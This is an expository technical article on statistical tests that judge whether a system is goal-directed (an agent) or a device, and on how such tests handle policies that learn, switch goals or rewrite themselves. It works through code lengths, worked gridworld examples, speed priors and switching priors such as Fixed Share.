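# Agent-versus-device tests on policies that learn, switch goals or rewrite themselves

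## How an agent-versus-device test scores behaviour, and why change troubles it

An agent-versus-device test statistically compares two descriptions of a system's behaviour. Under the agent hypothesis, the system pursues a goal, meaning that it approximately maximises some utility function. Under the device hypothesis, it maps inputs directly to outputs without a goal. An observer records the system's inputs and actions, calculates how probable the record is under each hypothesis, and prefers the one that makes the record more probable. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) gave the test its basic form in *Agents and Devices*.

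In that form, the test assumes that a single policy produced the whole record. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action after each possible history of inputs and actions. Many systems break this assumption. Animals learn while being observed, people set out for one place and change course for another, and a program can edit the code that chooses its next step.

### From stances to hypotheses

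The two hypotheses derive from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, the opponent traces the machine's physical state forward under the laws of nature. From the intentional stance, the opponent assumes the machine has certain goals and information, then works out its most reasonable move. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat, which on this reading turns off the boiler once it believes the room is warm enough.

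Orseau and colleagues ask whether a system is more simply described as an agent or as a device. Newtonian physics predicts the parabolic path of a falling stone, which saying that the stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. Their third example, the policy network of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, only reacts to the current board. Yet a mechanical description of it would be an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at Go" takes one line. Calling a system an agent therefore means that the agent description works best, and does not imply that the system does any planning internally.

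### Building the two sides

The observer treats the system as a box that receives one input and returns one action at each time step. The device side comes first. Each device d is a function from the history so far to probabilities for the next action, and the observer gives it a prior weight w(d), with all the weights adding up to 1. The probability of the recorded actions on the device hypothesis is then a weighted average, or mixture, over the whole class:

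D = Σ w(d) × P(actions | inputs, d)

Orseau and colleagues discuss a universal prior over every computable device, but their experiments use a far smaller class.

The agent side takes more work, because a goal alone does not determine the probability of an action. The observer also needs a model of the environment, a utility function u that assigns each moment a value between 0 and 1, and a discount factor that makes later utility count for less. The observer uses these to compute which actions at each step lead to the most utility in the long run. If the agent were assumed always to take a best action, a single slip would reduce the probability of the record to zero. Orseau and colleagues therefore use epsilon-greedy action, in which the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and one of the others at random with probability ε. If k of the n available actions tie for best, each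 of those has probability (1 − ε)/k and each of the rest has probability ε/(n − k).

The observer does not know ε either, and averages over all values from 0 to 1. The average has a closed form. Take four possible moves, exactly one best move at each step, and a record of T steps in which the system made the best move b times. The goal u then gives the record the probability

A(u) = 1/(T + 1) × 1/C(T, b) × (1/3)^(T − b)

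where C(T, b) is the number of ways of choosing b steps out of T. A flawless walk of 20 steps has probability 1/21, which is remarkably high when blind guessing would give one chance in about a trillion. Averaging over all the goals, each with its own prior weight w(u), gives the agent mixture A = Σ w(u) × A(u).

The last step is Bayes' rule. The observer gives the two hypotheses a prior probability of one half each, the halves cancel, and

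P(agent | record) = A / (A + D)

The device hypothesis gets the remaining probability. The two probabilities add up to 1 by construction, so the test cannot assign any probability to a third kind of explanation.

### Why a probability is also a code length

A long record has a tiny probability under any hypothesis, so it is easier to work with the logarithm. The code length of a record is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The name comes from data compression. For any probability distribution, there is a code in which the length of each record's codeword equals minus the log of the record's probability, up to rounding, so more probable records get shorter codewords. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* gives two reasons for choosing this code over others. Its length equals a standard statistical measure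 of fit, and no other code is shorter on average if the data follow the distribution.

The minimum description length principle is to prefer the hypothesis with the shortest code. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (Grünwald and Roos, 2019) shows that when a weighted average like A or D represents each class, this principle is formally the same as the Bayes factor method, the usual Bayesian way of comparing models. The hypothesis that makes the record more probable is then also the one that describes it more briefly.

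Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) gives a philosophical version of the criterion. Sending a picture of 900 black and white dots takes 900 bits if each dot is sent separately. If the picture consists of regular black bars with some stray dots, "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots" is much shorter, and Dennett counts the pattern as real because some such shorter description exists. An epsilon-greedy agent's behaviour can likewise be described as a goal plus exceptions. With four moves and ε = 0.1, encoding each best move takes 0.11 nats and each exception 3.40, compared with 1.39 for any move if all four are treated as equally likely. Describing the agent by its goal can therefore still be shorter even when a fair number of its moves are exceptions.

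The log odds are the device's code length minus the agent's. Positive values favour the agent, and

P(agent | record) = 1 / (1 + e^(−log odds))

Log odds of zero mean even chances, and log odds of +3 already mean 95% for the agent.

### Five walks through a gridworld

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves up, down, left or right through a walled grid containing a red, a green, a blue and a magenta balloon. They could steer the triangle through any sequence of moves, so the walks illustrate how the score responds to different kinds of movement, but were not independently known to come from an agent.

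The agent class contains four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon, with a reward of 1 for reaching that balloon. The observer solves the planning problem for each goal in advance. A device's move depends only on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it (wall, empty, or one of the four colours), which gives 24 possible contexts. The device class contains all 4^24, or roughly 3 × 10^14, tables that assign one move to each context, as well as noisy versions of these tables.

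With a uniform prior, the device mixture gives each move a probability of (times the move was already seen in this context + 1) / (earlier visits to this context + 4). Four times in one of the walks, the triangle had a wall ahead after moving up, and each time it went right. The four moves have probabilities 1/4, 2/5, 3/6 and 4/7, whose product is 1/35, or 3.56 nats, compared with 5.55 nats for four uniform guesses. The predictions become more confident as the record grows, but only the observer is learning, since every device in the class is one fixed table.

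The table below gives the results for the walks without a change of goal, with code lengths in nats. The first two columns determine the log odds and the final column.

| Walk | Device | Agent | Log odds | P(agent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | −19.47 | about 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Turning when a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | −25.46 | about 9 × 10⁻¹² |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | +6.85 | 0.999 |
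| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | +11.49 | 0.99999 |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | −2.47 | 0.08 |

For the straight walk, e^6.85 is about 944, so the odds are about 944 to 1 in favour of the agent. The clumsy walk to the blue balloon scores even higher because, according to Orseau and colleagues, the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detour. They also argue that we are less tempted to say the wall-follower wants to avoid walls once we have a simple reactive rule for its behaviour. That may be right, but "avoid walls" was not among the four goals, so the 25 nats do not measure how well that goal would have scored.

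The random walk is the most instructive of the five because it shows that the posterior only ranks the two hypotheses against each other. Encoding 100 moves by guessing uniformly among four options takes 100 × ln 4, or 138.6 nats. The code is longer than that under both hypotheses, so neither compresses the record, yet the log odds of −2.47 still give the device a probability of 0.92. To judge whether either hypothesis is any good, an observer has to look at the code lengths themselves.

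### What the sum does to a record with a break in it

A code length builds up one step at a time. van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, describe it as the accumulated loss from predicting each item in turn, given everything before it. The log odds are accordingly a running total:

log odds = Σ over t of [ln A(action t | past) − ln D(action t | past)]

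Each step raises or lowers the total, and the final total does not show when the evidence came in. If several policies produced the record one after another, the observer still scores it as if a single policy had.

Suppose the triangle makes ten perfect moves toward one balloon and then ten toward another, with no move that serves both. Each goal accounts for only half of the record, and the formula for A(u) gives a loss of 26.2 nats, close to the 27.7 for blind guessing. Scoring the same moves as two separate walks, each with its own goal, gives 2.4 nats per walk, or 4.8 in total. Pooling the two stretches also raises the loss for the device hypothesis, but by less. If one fixed table moves up ten times in some context and its successor moves right ten times in the same context, the pooled loss is 19.6 nats, against 11.3 when the stretches are scored separately. The separate figures leave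 out the nats needed to specify where the break falls and which goal applies when. Pooling therefore penalises the two hypotheses by different amounts, and the difference enters the log odds as if it were evidence about agency. In the one walk where Orseau and colleagues changed the goal midway, the agent hypothesis without any provision for switching does worse than the device hypothesis.

A record of this kind usually fits neither class, which statisticians call misspecification. Each hypothesis has a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra code length per step that its best member needs compared with the process that produced the data. In the long run, the log odds of agent over device change at a rate equal to the device's divergence minus the agent's. They therefore grow without limit in favour of whichever hypothesis fits better on average, even if both fit badly.

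The drift can take a long time to show. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) describes the method as becoming "overconfident before it becomes reliable", using the example of a fair coin and two wrong models of it. If one model puts the chance of heads at 0.4 and the other at 0.6, they are equally wrong, and the posterior would ideally be near one half. But after 1,000 tosses it lies between 0.01 and 0.99 in only 27% of datasets, and after a million tosses in fewer than 1%. In the rest, one model or the other, at random, is judged nearly certain. If the first model instead puts the chance at 0.42, it is slightly less wrong and must eventually win. But its advantage is only 0.0074 nats per toss, or 7.4 nats over 1,000 tosses, while chance fluctuations over those tosses have a standard deviation of about 11.5. In 14.8% of datasets of that size, the worse model has a posterior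 above 0.99.

Their theory covers independent draws from one source, which rarely describes behaviour. The trouble also extends beyond comparisons of two simple models. According to *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014), in larger models too, some bad distribution is substantially more likely to win by chance when the model is misspecified than when it is correct. In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020) reanalysed a well-known comparison of nine macroeconomic models that had given one of them a probability of 0.99. When they resampled the data, some model passed 0.99 in 35% of the resamples, but five different models did so across the resamples. For linear regression, they trace such overconfidence to models that approximate the truth in very different ways, have many free parameters not shared between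 them, and underestimate the variability of the data. The gridworld test is not a regression, but it seems to meet the first two conditions. The device class has 72 free probabilities (three in each of 24 contexts), the agent class has one ε and a choice among four goals, and the two classes have almost nothing in common.

When a policy changes, which hypothesis fits "less badly on average" also depends on when the recording starts and stops. Suppose a system's behaviour favours the agent hypothesis by 0.3 nats per step for 100 steps, then favours the device hypothesis by 0.2 nats per step after its policy changes. The log odds reach +30 at the change. At step 200, with half the record made by the new policy, they are still +10, which is near-certainty for the agent. They fall to zero at step 250 and −10 at step 300. A recording that started at step 101 would favour the device throughout.

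Van Erven and colleagues measured a similar reversal in the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. They compared a model that predicts each character from the one before it with a model that uses the two before. After some 100,000 characters, the simpler model was ahead by about 40,000 bits. The richer model predicted better from then on, but its total did not catch up until about 310,000 characters, and until then the standard Bayesian average kept following the worse predictor. They attribute this lag to an implicit assumption that one model is best at all sample sizes. The reversal happened because the richer model needed more text before it could predict well, not because Wilde's writing changed. The same could happen in the gridworld, where filling in a device table takes many visits and learning a goal takes few, so log odds that change direction are not enough to show that the policy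 changed.

### Three kinds of change

Different processes can look like a changing policy to an observer who has only the record. The first is learning, in which the system's own experience updates its policy while it acts. A rat that wanders through a maze on Monday and runs straight to the food on Friday may have wanted the food all week. An epsilon-greedy description treats many of Monday's moves as exceptions and has to use a single ε for both days. The general definition in Orseau and colleagues does allow an agent to start out uncertain about its environment and update its beliefs, but their gridworld agents know the map from the first step. Learning also doesn't require a goal. A reflex that weakens with repetition changes with experience too, and one can describe it without mentioning a goal.

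A system that switches goals may be competent throughout, but its utility function changes, and with it the set of best moves. The change in behaviour tends to be sharper than in learning, and the behaviour before the switch and the behaviour after it may each fit the agent hypothesis very well. Goal switching is the only kind of change that Orseau and colleagues build into their experiments.

The remaining case is self-rewriting, where the system's actions include edits to the code or parameters that determine its later actions. The system makes this change itself, possibly to serve a goal, and the new policy may not resemble the old one. Whether the edit appears in the record depends on what the observer counts as an output. The kinds of change can also mix, as when a program that learns from its mistakes rewrites its own learning rule.

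There are four views of how the test should treat such systems. The first is that a system that learns or rewrites itself still follows one rule, since a policy takes the whole history into account, so the observer only needs a class of hypotheses rich enough to contain that rule. The second is that a changing policy is a sequence of fixed ones, so the observer should let the best description change over time, with a penalty for each change. The third is that the observer should describe the goal together with how the system learns, and score the pair as one hypothesis. The fourth is that the verdict is relative to the observer, which is in the spirit of two papers. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) studies when one can treat a system as if it were an agent. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), questions whether anyone can in principle sort agents from non-agents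 by fixing a class of each and checking behaviour against them.

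## First view: a system that learns or rewrites itself is still one rule

A policy can depend on everything the system has seen and done so far. Suppose a rat in a two-armed maze follows the rule "go to the arm where the last food was, and choose at random if there has been no food yet". Its runs on Friday look different from its runs on Monday, but the rule is the same on both days. On the first view, all change in behaviour works this way. The word "non-stationary" then describes the observer's class of hypotheses, which leaves out the part of the history that drives the change.

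### One function over whole histories

The framework for this view comes from universal artificial intelligence, a mathematical theory of agents that can cope with any computable environment. Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* models the policy as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a private working tape, and in each cycle it writes an action on a second tape and then reads the environment's reply from a third. Hutter treats this machine as equivalent to a function from the inputs so far to the outputs so far, provided that no output depends on a later input.

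This model already covers self-rewriting. The machine can store a program on its working tape, run it, overwrite parts of it and run the result. Seen from outside, the machine computes the same function of the history before and after the edit. The model assumes that the environment cannot access the working tape, an assumption that some formal models of self-modification drop.

Later work, such as *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), kept this definition. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) represents both environments and policies with the same kind of mathematical object, which gives probabilities for the next symbol given everything before it. Few people object to describing changing weather as one process whose next state depends on its past, and the framework describes the system under test in the same way.

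A rule can also refer to the time, because the length of the history gives the current step. Ten moves up followed by ten moves right in the same context took 19.6 nats to encode with a single gridworld table. The rule "up for ten steps, then right" predicts all twenty moves with certainty, so the observer only has to encode the rule itself.

### Learning is relative to a basis

In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023) distinguish learners from other fixed functions relative to a set of policies that the observer chooses, called the basis. They call any function from histories to action probabilities an agent, so the term also covers devices. A learning rule selects one member of the basis for each history, and the basis generates the agent if the agent's action probabilities always match those of the selected member. An agent is a continual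 learner relative to the basis if the basis generates it and its action probabilities never settle permanently on those of a single member.

They prove that for any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. Any policy therefore counts as a search through some set of other policies. This can mean very little, as the wall-following triangle in the gridworld shows. Suppose the basis has four policies: always up, always down, always left and always right. At each step the triangle does what one of them would do, and since it turns at every wall, it never settles on one. It therefore never stops learning relative to this basis, although it never changes relative to a basis that contains its own 24-entry table.

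Their experiment shows the same relativity in Q-learning, an ordinary learning algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state. Abel and colleagues placed it in a grid that switched between ten hidden tasks with probability 0.001 per step. One version kept adjusting its estimates at a constant rate, while the other reduced the rate to zero. Over 250 runs, the constant-rate version earned more reward. That version is a continual learner relative to the basis of all fixed tables of estimates, but the whole algorithm, including its starting estimates and update formula, is one function of the history.

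Abel and colleagues consider the objection that this makes the notion of learning empty. They conjecture that any definition of learning must rest on some arbitrary reference object, but add that in practice engineering determines the choice. In a neural network, each setting of the weights is a member of the basis, and gradient descent selects the next one. This answer works for the engineer who built the network, but not for an observer who has only inputs and actions and can't determine the architecture from them. Even knowing the basis may not be enough, since Abel and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can decide in every case whether an agent ever settles on a member of it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) applies the result to adaptivity and cites Lotfi Zadeh's 1963 remark that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

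In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that the study of agents that keep learning is hindered by two standard tools, the Markov decision process, in which only the current state matters for what comes next, and the focus on optimal policies. The history-based definition avoids the first because its policies depend on whole histories. Orseau and colleagues use both tools in their gridworld test, where they replace histories with grid positions and solve a Markov decision process for each goal.

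### What an edit adds to the code length

For an observer with unlimited computing power, the first view gives exact prices. Let the device class contain every computable device, and give each device d the prior weight 2^(−ℓ(d)), where ℓ(d) is the length in bits of its program on some chosen reference computer. The device mixture D is a sum of positive terms, so it is at least as large as any one of them:

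D ≥ 2^(−ℓ(d)) × P(actions | inputs, d)

The mixture's code length exceeds that of the device d by at most ℓ(d) × ln 2 nats, however long the record is. The observer does not need to know which program is running, and the program's description is counted only once. As long as the system is computable, the device class now contains the process that produced the record, so the misspecification that made the log odds drift disappears on the device side.

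Suppose first that a program p rewrites itself, computing its edits from the recorded inputs and its own earlier actions. A short loop can run the stored program, apply each edit the program issues, and continue. If the loop takes c bits, then the loop and the original program together form one fixed device of ℓ(p) + c bits that reproduces all the behaviour, however many edits there are and however large the final program is. A 1,000-bit program that uses its inputs to build itself up to a million bits still counts as 1,000 + c bits, because the test scores actions given the inputs and does not count the bits in the inputs themselves.

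The same holds for trained networks. The starting weights and the training procedure would be enough to describe AlphaGo's policy network if the record contained all the training data. The device description should then be much shorter than a full list of weights.

Edits that depend on private randomness cost more. If the program tosses coins that the observer cannot see, the observer averages over the possible outcomes r:

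P(actions | inputs) = Σ P(r) × P(actions | inputs, r)

This sum is at least as large as the term for the outcome that occurred, so the extra code length is at most −ln P(r). A random choice among 16 replacement modules adds at most 2.77 nats, and a hundred fair coin tosses add at most 69.3. Tosses that don't affect the actions add nothing, because the probabilities of outcomes that lead to the same actions are summed. Each new choice can add more length, so a system that picks one of four programs at random every ten steps can add 139 nats over 1,000 steps.

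Finally, an engineer may install new code that appears nowhere in the record. The fixed device is then "run p until step s, then run the patch", and its description grows by at most the length needed to specify the patch and s. A one-kilobyte patch is 8,192 bits, or about 5,678 nats, and is counted only once. If s is near one million, stating it in a simple code adds about 40 bits. Over a million steps, the patch and s together add less than 0.006 nats per step.

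For short records, the guarantee that one rule covers everything is true but almost useless. With four possible moves, listing each move takes 2 bits, so even a one-kilobyte patch that predicted every later move perfectly would need 4,096 moves after the change to save as many bits as it takes up. The gridworld walks run to 100 steps at most, so the observer would do better to list the moves or find a cruder rule.

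### A ceiling on the odds for "agent"

A device class that can absorb any amount of learning and editing can also absorb goals. If a program can compute the probabilities that the agent mixture A gives to actions, that program is itself a member of the universal device class. Orseau and colleagues describe it as an "interpreter" for all agents. If the interpreter takes k bits, then

D ≥ 2^(−k) × A, and therefore log odds = ln(A/D) ≤ k × ln 2

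No record, however long, can raise the log odds above this limit. With k = 1,000, the limit is 693 nats. A record that favoured the agent by 0.3 nats per step would reach it after 2,310 steps, and further purposeful behaviour would not raise the log odds.

Log odds of 693 are practically certainty, but this ceiling depends on k, which depends on the reference computer. In a programming language where planning is a built-in command, the interpreter might take only three bits. The log odds could then never exceed 2.08, and the probability of "agent" could never exceed 8/9. By the invariance theorem, changing the language changes program lengths by no more than a constant. That guarantee is enough when the evidence grows without limit. Here the evidence for the agent is itself at most a constant, so a change of language can remove nearly all of it.

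The limit applies in only one direction. If the agent class is small, a learner can have any number of habits that none of the listed goals explains, so the log odds can fall without bound. An observer who widens the device class to account for change, but not the agent class, biases the test.

The derivation covers agents whose action probabilities a program can compute. This excludes AIXI, the ideal agent of Hutter's theory, which considers every computable environment. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) calls AIXI a formal definition rather than an algorithm, because a program can only approximate its choices in successive steps, with no way to determine when the result is correct. Orseau and colleagues mention inverting AIXI as the universal form of the agent side, but no observer could do this exactly.

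### Charging for computing time

Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening the ceiling with a speed prior, which gives less weight to programs that take longer to run. The idea comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose a variant in which a program p that needs t steps to print the record has weight

2^(−|p|) / t

where |p| is its length in bits. The program then costs |p| + log₂ t bits, so each doubling of the running time adds one bit. They show that Schmidhuber's original is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to the weight 2^(−2|p|)/t, in which every bit of program counts twice. Under that version, the one-kilobyte patch would cost 16,384 bits.

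The penalty on the interpreter now includes the time it spends planning. Searching 20 moves ahead with four options at each move means checking 4^20 sequences, about a trillion. Over a record of 1,000 steps, this adds roughly 50 bits to the penalty, which raises the ceiling on the log odds by about 35 nats. The increase is modest for so much computation because the penalty grows only with the logarithm of the time.

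How far the ceiling rises therefore depends on how hard the planning is. Filan and colleagues prove that if a program can estimate a source's probabilities in polynomial time, the expected extra code length of their speed prior grows no faster than the logarithm of the record's length. Applied to actions, this means a device needs little extra code to imitate an agent with an efficient planner. The ceiling rises in proportion to the record's length only if planning time grows exponentially with that length.

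Penalizing devices for computation time can bias the test toward agents. A utility function may depend on the whole history, so for any deterministic device one can write down a goal that gives utility 1 whenever the system does what the device would do. An agent with that goal behaves the same way as the device but receives no penalty for planning, because the test works out the best actions for each goal without counting the computation time. Orseau and colleagues warn that everything may then look like an agent. As an example of a correction, they suggest lowering the prior weight of a goal u from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to 2^(−2ℓ(u)).

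The effect of this correction depends on which speed prior is used with it. Ignoring small constants, suppose a device is 50 bits long and runs for t steps. Under the variant of Filan and colleagues, the device scores 50 + log₂ t bits and its twin scores 100, so the twin has the lower score only if the device needs more than 2^50 steps, about 10^15. Under Schmidhuber's version, the device scores 100 + log₂ t bits, so doubling the length of the goal only makes the two length terms equal, and the twin still has the lower score whenever the device is slow. The correction looks like a rough adjustment rather than a principled penalty for planning, and the gridworld experiments did not use it.

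Both speed priors are also impractical. Filan and colleagues give an algorithm that approximates Schmidhuber's version in exponential time and another that approximates their own in doubly exponential time. They also prove that polynomial time is not enough for either. If it were, a polynomial-time program could always print the symbol the predictor considers less likely. The predictor would then be wrong at every step, but the loss bounds allow it only a logarithmic number of errors on any sequence computable in polynomial time.

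### Observers with limited computing power

A real observer has to approximate the average over rules, and a trained neural network can do this in some simple cases. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of network on binary sequences of 256 symbols. Each sequence was divided into segments, and the symbols within a segment were tosses of a coin with a fixed bias. The networks received the symbols but not the biases or the segment boundaries. Training minimised the code length of the sequences, and the best possible predictor for this is the Bayesian mixture over all the sources in the training distribution.

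After training, the researchers froze the weights and compared the networks with exact Bayesian algorithms, which use a form of switching prior to average over possible switching points. On 10,000 new sequences from the same distribution, the best training run of every architecture came close to the optimum, though the simplest recurrent network did slightly worse on one type of source. When segments all had the same length, the networks learned to predict the switches perfectly.

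These networks illustrate the first view. Their predictions adapt within a few symbols of a switch, and an observer would naturally say that they are learning, but their weights stay fixed. The adaptation happens in their activations, which carry the history forward. Genewein and colleagues prove that a predictor without memory, however large, cannot in general match the Bayesian mixture. They also point to a system from the same year that was trained on 25 billion simulated tasks. With its weights fixed, it adapted to new tasks within tens or hundreds of seconds of interaction.

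When the networks observed sequences with a different pattern of switches from their training data, they performed much like the exact algorithm for the training pattern, which is not optimal for the new one. Their predictions also got worse on sequences longer than 256 symbols, in tests of up to 4,096. Genewein and colleagues expect the results to extend beyond coin tosses but call this speculative, and they can give no formal guarantees.

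An agent-device test could use such a network for the device side, since it supplies a probability for every next action. Kinds of change that were common in training would then add little to the code length, while unfamiliar ones would add a lot. The log odds would again reach a ceiling in practice if the training data included enough goal-directed behaviour, because the network would predict an agent's moves about as well as predictions based on its goal.

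## Second view: a changing policy is a sequence of fixed ones

An observer who cannot average over every computable rule can keep a short list of fixed policies and let the system switch between them at changepoints, the time steps at which one description stops applying and another starts. For example, the observer can say that the rat in the maze "wanders at random until Wednesday and heads for the food after that", without explaining why it changed. Each changepoint has to add to the code length. Otherwise, the observer could give every step a hypothesis that happens to predict it, and any record would look like a perfect fit.

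### A code that names each change

The most direct code states how many segments the record has, where each new segment starts, and which hypothesis applies in each. For T steps, m segments and k hypotheses, with all options equally likely, this takes

ln T + ln C(T − 1, m − 1) + m ln k

nats. Take again the walk with ten perfect moves toward each of two balloons. With 20 steps, two segments and four goals, the three terms are 3.0, 2.9 and 2.8, or 8.7 nats together. The two walks scored separately add 4.8 nats, so the total is 13.5, about half of the 26.2 nats that either goal needs for the whole record.

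This code uses only one segmentation, even if a break one step later would fit almost as well. A switching prior instead gives a weight to every sequence of hypotheses, one hypothesis per step, and averages over them. The resulting code length is never more than the code length for any single sequence plus the negative log of that sequence's weight. But four goals and 20 steps allow 4^20 sequences, about a trillion. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) point out in *Context Tree Switching* that this growth makes a direct sum intractable.

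If the chance of a switch depends only on the time, all sequences with the magenta balloon as the goal at step 12 continue in the same way, whatever their earlier goals were. The observer can therefore add up their weights and store one number per hypothesis, which makes the work proportional to k × T.

### Fixed Share

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth used this shortcut in Fixed Share, an algorithm from 1998 for tracking whichever of several predictors is currently best. The observer picks a switching rate α in advance. At each step, the observer predicts with the weighted average of the hypotheses, updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and then redistributes a share α of the total:

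new weight = (1 − α) × posterior + α × initial weight

With α = 0 this is the ordinary Bayesian mixture, and with α = 1 the observer forgets everything after each step.

The extra code length, compared with using the best hypothesis in each of m segments, is at most

m ln k − (m − 1) ln α − (T − m) ln(1 − α)

The terms are the extra code length needed to identify the hypotheses and to encode the switches and the steps without a switch. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, call this excess the regret and stress that the bound holds for any data, whatever their source.

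The weak point is the choice of the switching rate α. Suppose a record of 1,000 steps has three segments and the observer has four hypotheses. At the best rate, about 0.002, the bound is 18.6 nats. If the observer sets α to 0.1, the bound rises to 114 nats, because each of the 997 steps without a switch now adds 0.105. A rate of 0.00001 is wrong by a larger factor but gives only 27 nats, so an observer who is unsure should guess low. The observer can also average over all rates, which adds at most ln 2 + ½ ln T nats to the bound at the best rate, or 4.1 nats here. The standard method for this takes time proportional to the square of the record's length.

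### A switching rate that falls over time

Orseau and colleagues avoid choosing a rate. They adapt a prior from *Context Tree Switching* in which the rate falls as the record grows. After step t, the update is

new weight = t/(t + 1) × posterior + 1/(t + 1) × initial weight

If the policy never changes, the best hypothesis keeps a fraction 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × t/(t + 1) of its weight, which equals 1/(t + 1). Allowing for switches that never happen therefore adds at most ln(t + 1) nats of loss, which is 4.6 nats after 100 steps and 13.8 after a million.

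A switch after step s replaces the factor s/(s + 1) with 1/(s + 1) × 1/k, which adds ln s + ln k nats to the penalty. Orseau and colleagues round this up to ln(t + 1) plus the log of the number of hypotheses. In the original version, a switch always leads to a different hypothesis, so ln(k − 1) replaces ln k. Veness and colleagues prove that the total penalty for a sequence with j switches is at most (j + 1)(ln k + ln T).

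An example with two hypotheses shows how the update works. A system with the "left goal" moves left with probability 0.9, and one with the "right goal" moves left with probability 0.1. Both hypotheses start with weight one half, and the recorded moves are left, left, right, right.

| Step | Action | Weight of "left goal" | Probability of the action | Posterior of "left goal" | New weight of "left goal" |
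|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | left | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.900 | 1/2 × 0.900 + 1/2 × 0.5 = 0.700 |
| 2 | left | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.955 | 2/3 × 0.955 + 1/3 × 0.5 = 0.803 |
| 3 | right | 0.803 | 0.258 | 0.312 | 3/4 × 0.312 + 1/4 × 0.5 = 0.359 |
| 4 | right | 0.359 | 0.613 | 0.059 | 4/5 × 0.059 + 1/5 × 0.5 = 0.147 |

At step 3, for example, the probability of moving right is 0.803 × 0.1 + 0.197 × 0.9 = 0.258. The product of the four probabilities is 0.052, a log loss of 2.95 nats. An ordinary mixture gives the same actions probabilities of 0.50, 0.82, 0.11 and 0.18, a log loss of 4.82 nats. Its final posterior is 50% for each goal, while the switching mixture's is 94% for the goal on the right.

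Blind guessing would take 2.77 nats, so four steps are too few for the switching code to do better. For ten moves left followed by ten moves right, the switching code takes at most 8.8 nats, compared with 13.9 for blind guessing and 24.1 for the ordinary mixture.

### The catch-up effect

The ordinary mixture does badly after a change because a hypothesis has to make up all its past losses before it regains influence. Under the falling rate, every hypothesis keeps at least 1/(t + 1) of its initial weight, so the deficit it has to make up never exceeds about ln(t + 1) + ln k nats.

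Van Erven and colleagues named the problem the catch-up phenomenon and illustrated it with their *Dorian Gray* test. Their remedy, the switch distribution, averages over lists of switching points and the models used between them. In that test, it starts to predict like the richer model almost as soon as that model becomes the better one, so it keeps the simple model's early savings and adds the richer model's later ones. By character 310,000, where the two models have used the same total number of bits, it should have saved roughly 40,000 bits compared with the ordinary mixture. For comparison, with the falling switch rate used in *Context Tree Switching*, the bound on the extra bits needed for one switch between two models over that length is 38.5.

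If the prior gives probability one half to "no switches at all", the switch distribution's code is at most one bit longer than the ordinary mixture's on any record.

In an agent-device test, the obvious use of this view is for a learner whose early, unskilled steps count against the agent hypothesis. Suppose a system with four possible moves chooses at random for 100 steps and makes the best move 25 times. Over the next 100 steps it makes the best move 95 times. With one error rate ε for the whole record, the code length under the true goal is 225 nats, or 226 including the nats needed to specify which of four goals it is.

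Orseau and colleagues' switching prior would hardly help this system. They found that the prior does not combine well with their average over all values of the error rate ε, so they ran 50 copies of it, each with a fixed ε, and averaged the copies. Because only the goal can change within a copy, this method suits a competent system that switches goals, not one that keeps its goal and gets better at reaching it.

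To cover the learner, the observer can list pairs of a goal and an error rate, which gives 4 × 50 = 200 hypotheses. Specifying two of them and one switch after step 100 takes 20.5 nats, and the whole code takes at most 185 nats. A device description of 205 nats would be 21 nats shorter than the agent description without the switch, but 20 nats longer than the one with it.

At an error rate of 0.75, each of the four moves has a probability of about 1/4 whichever one is best, so all four goals fit the random phase equally well. The early steps are therefore still not evidence for a goal. Switching only keeps that phase from worsening the fit of the later steps.

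An observer could also apply the same update to the agent and device hypotheses themselves. In the earlier example, the record favours the agent by 0.3 nats per step for 100 steps and then the device by 0.2 nats per step. The ordinary log odds return to zero only at step 250. With the falling rate, the device's weight after step 100 is at least 1/202, so the log odds are at most 5.3 and reach zero by step 127. These log odds indicate which hypothesis currently predicts better, so an observer who wants a verdict on the whole record still has to compare total code lengths.

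### Priors that settle and priors that keep switching

A network's weights may stay fixed after training, while a person may keep changing goals for as long as we observe them. Switching priors differ in whether they allow the changes to stop.

Fixed Share gives zero probability to the event that switching ends, because its switching rate is constant. The falling rate does too, although switches become rarer, because the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit. Under the falling rate, the system draws a new hypothesis on average about 6.5 times in the first 1,000 steps and another 2.3 times by step 10,000. Because the sum never stops growing, the penalty for an unchanging record also keeps growing, as ln(t + 1).

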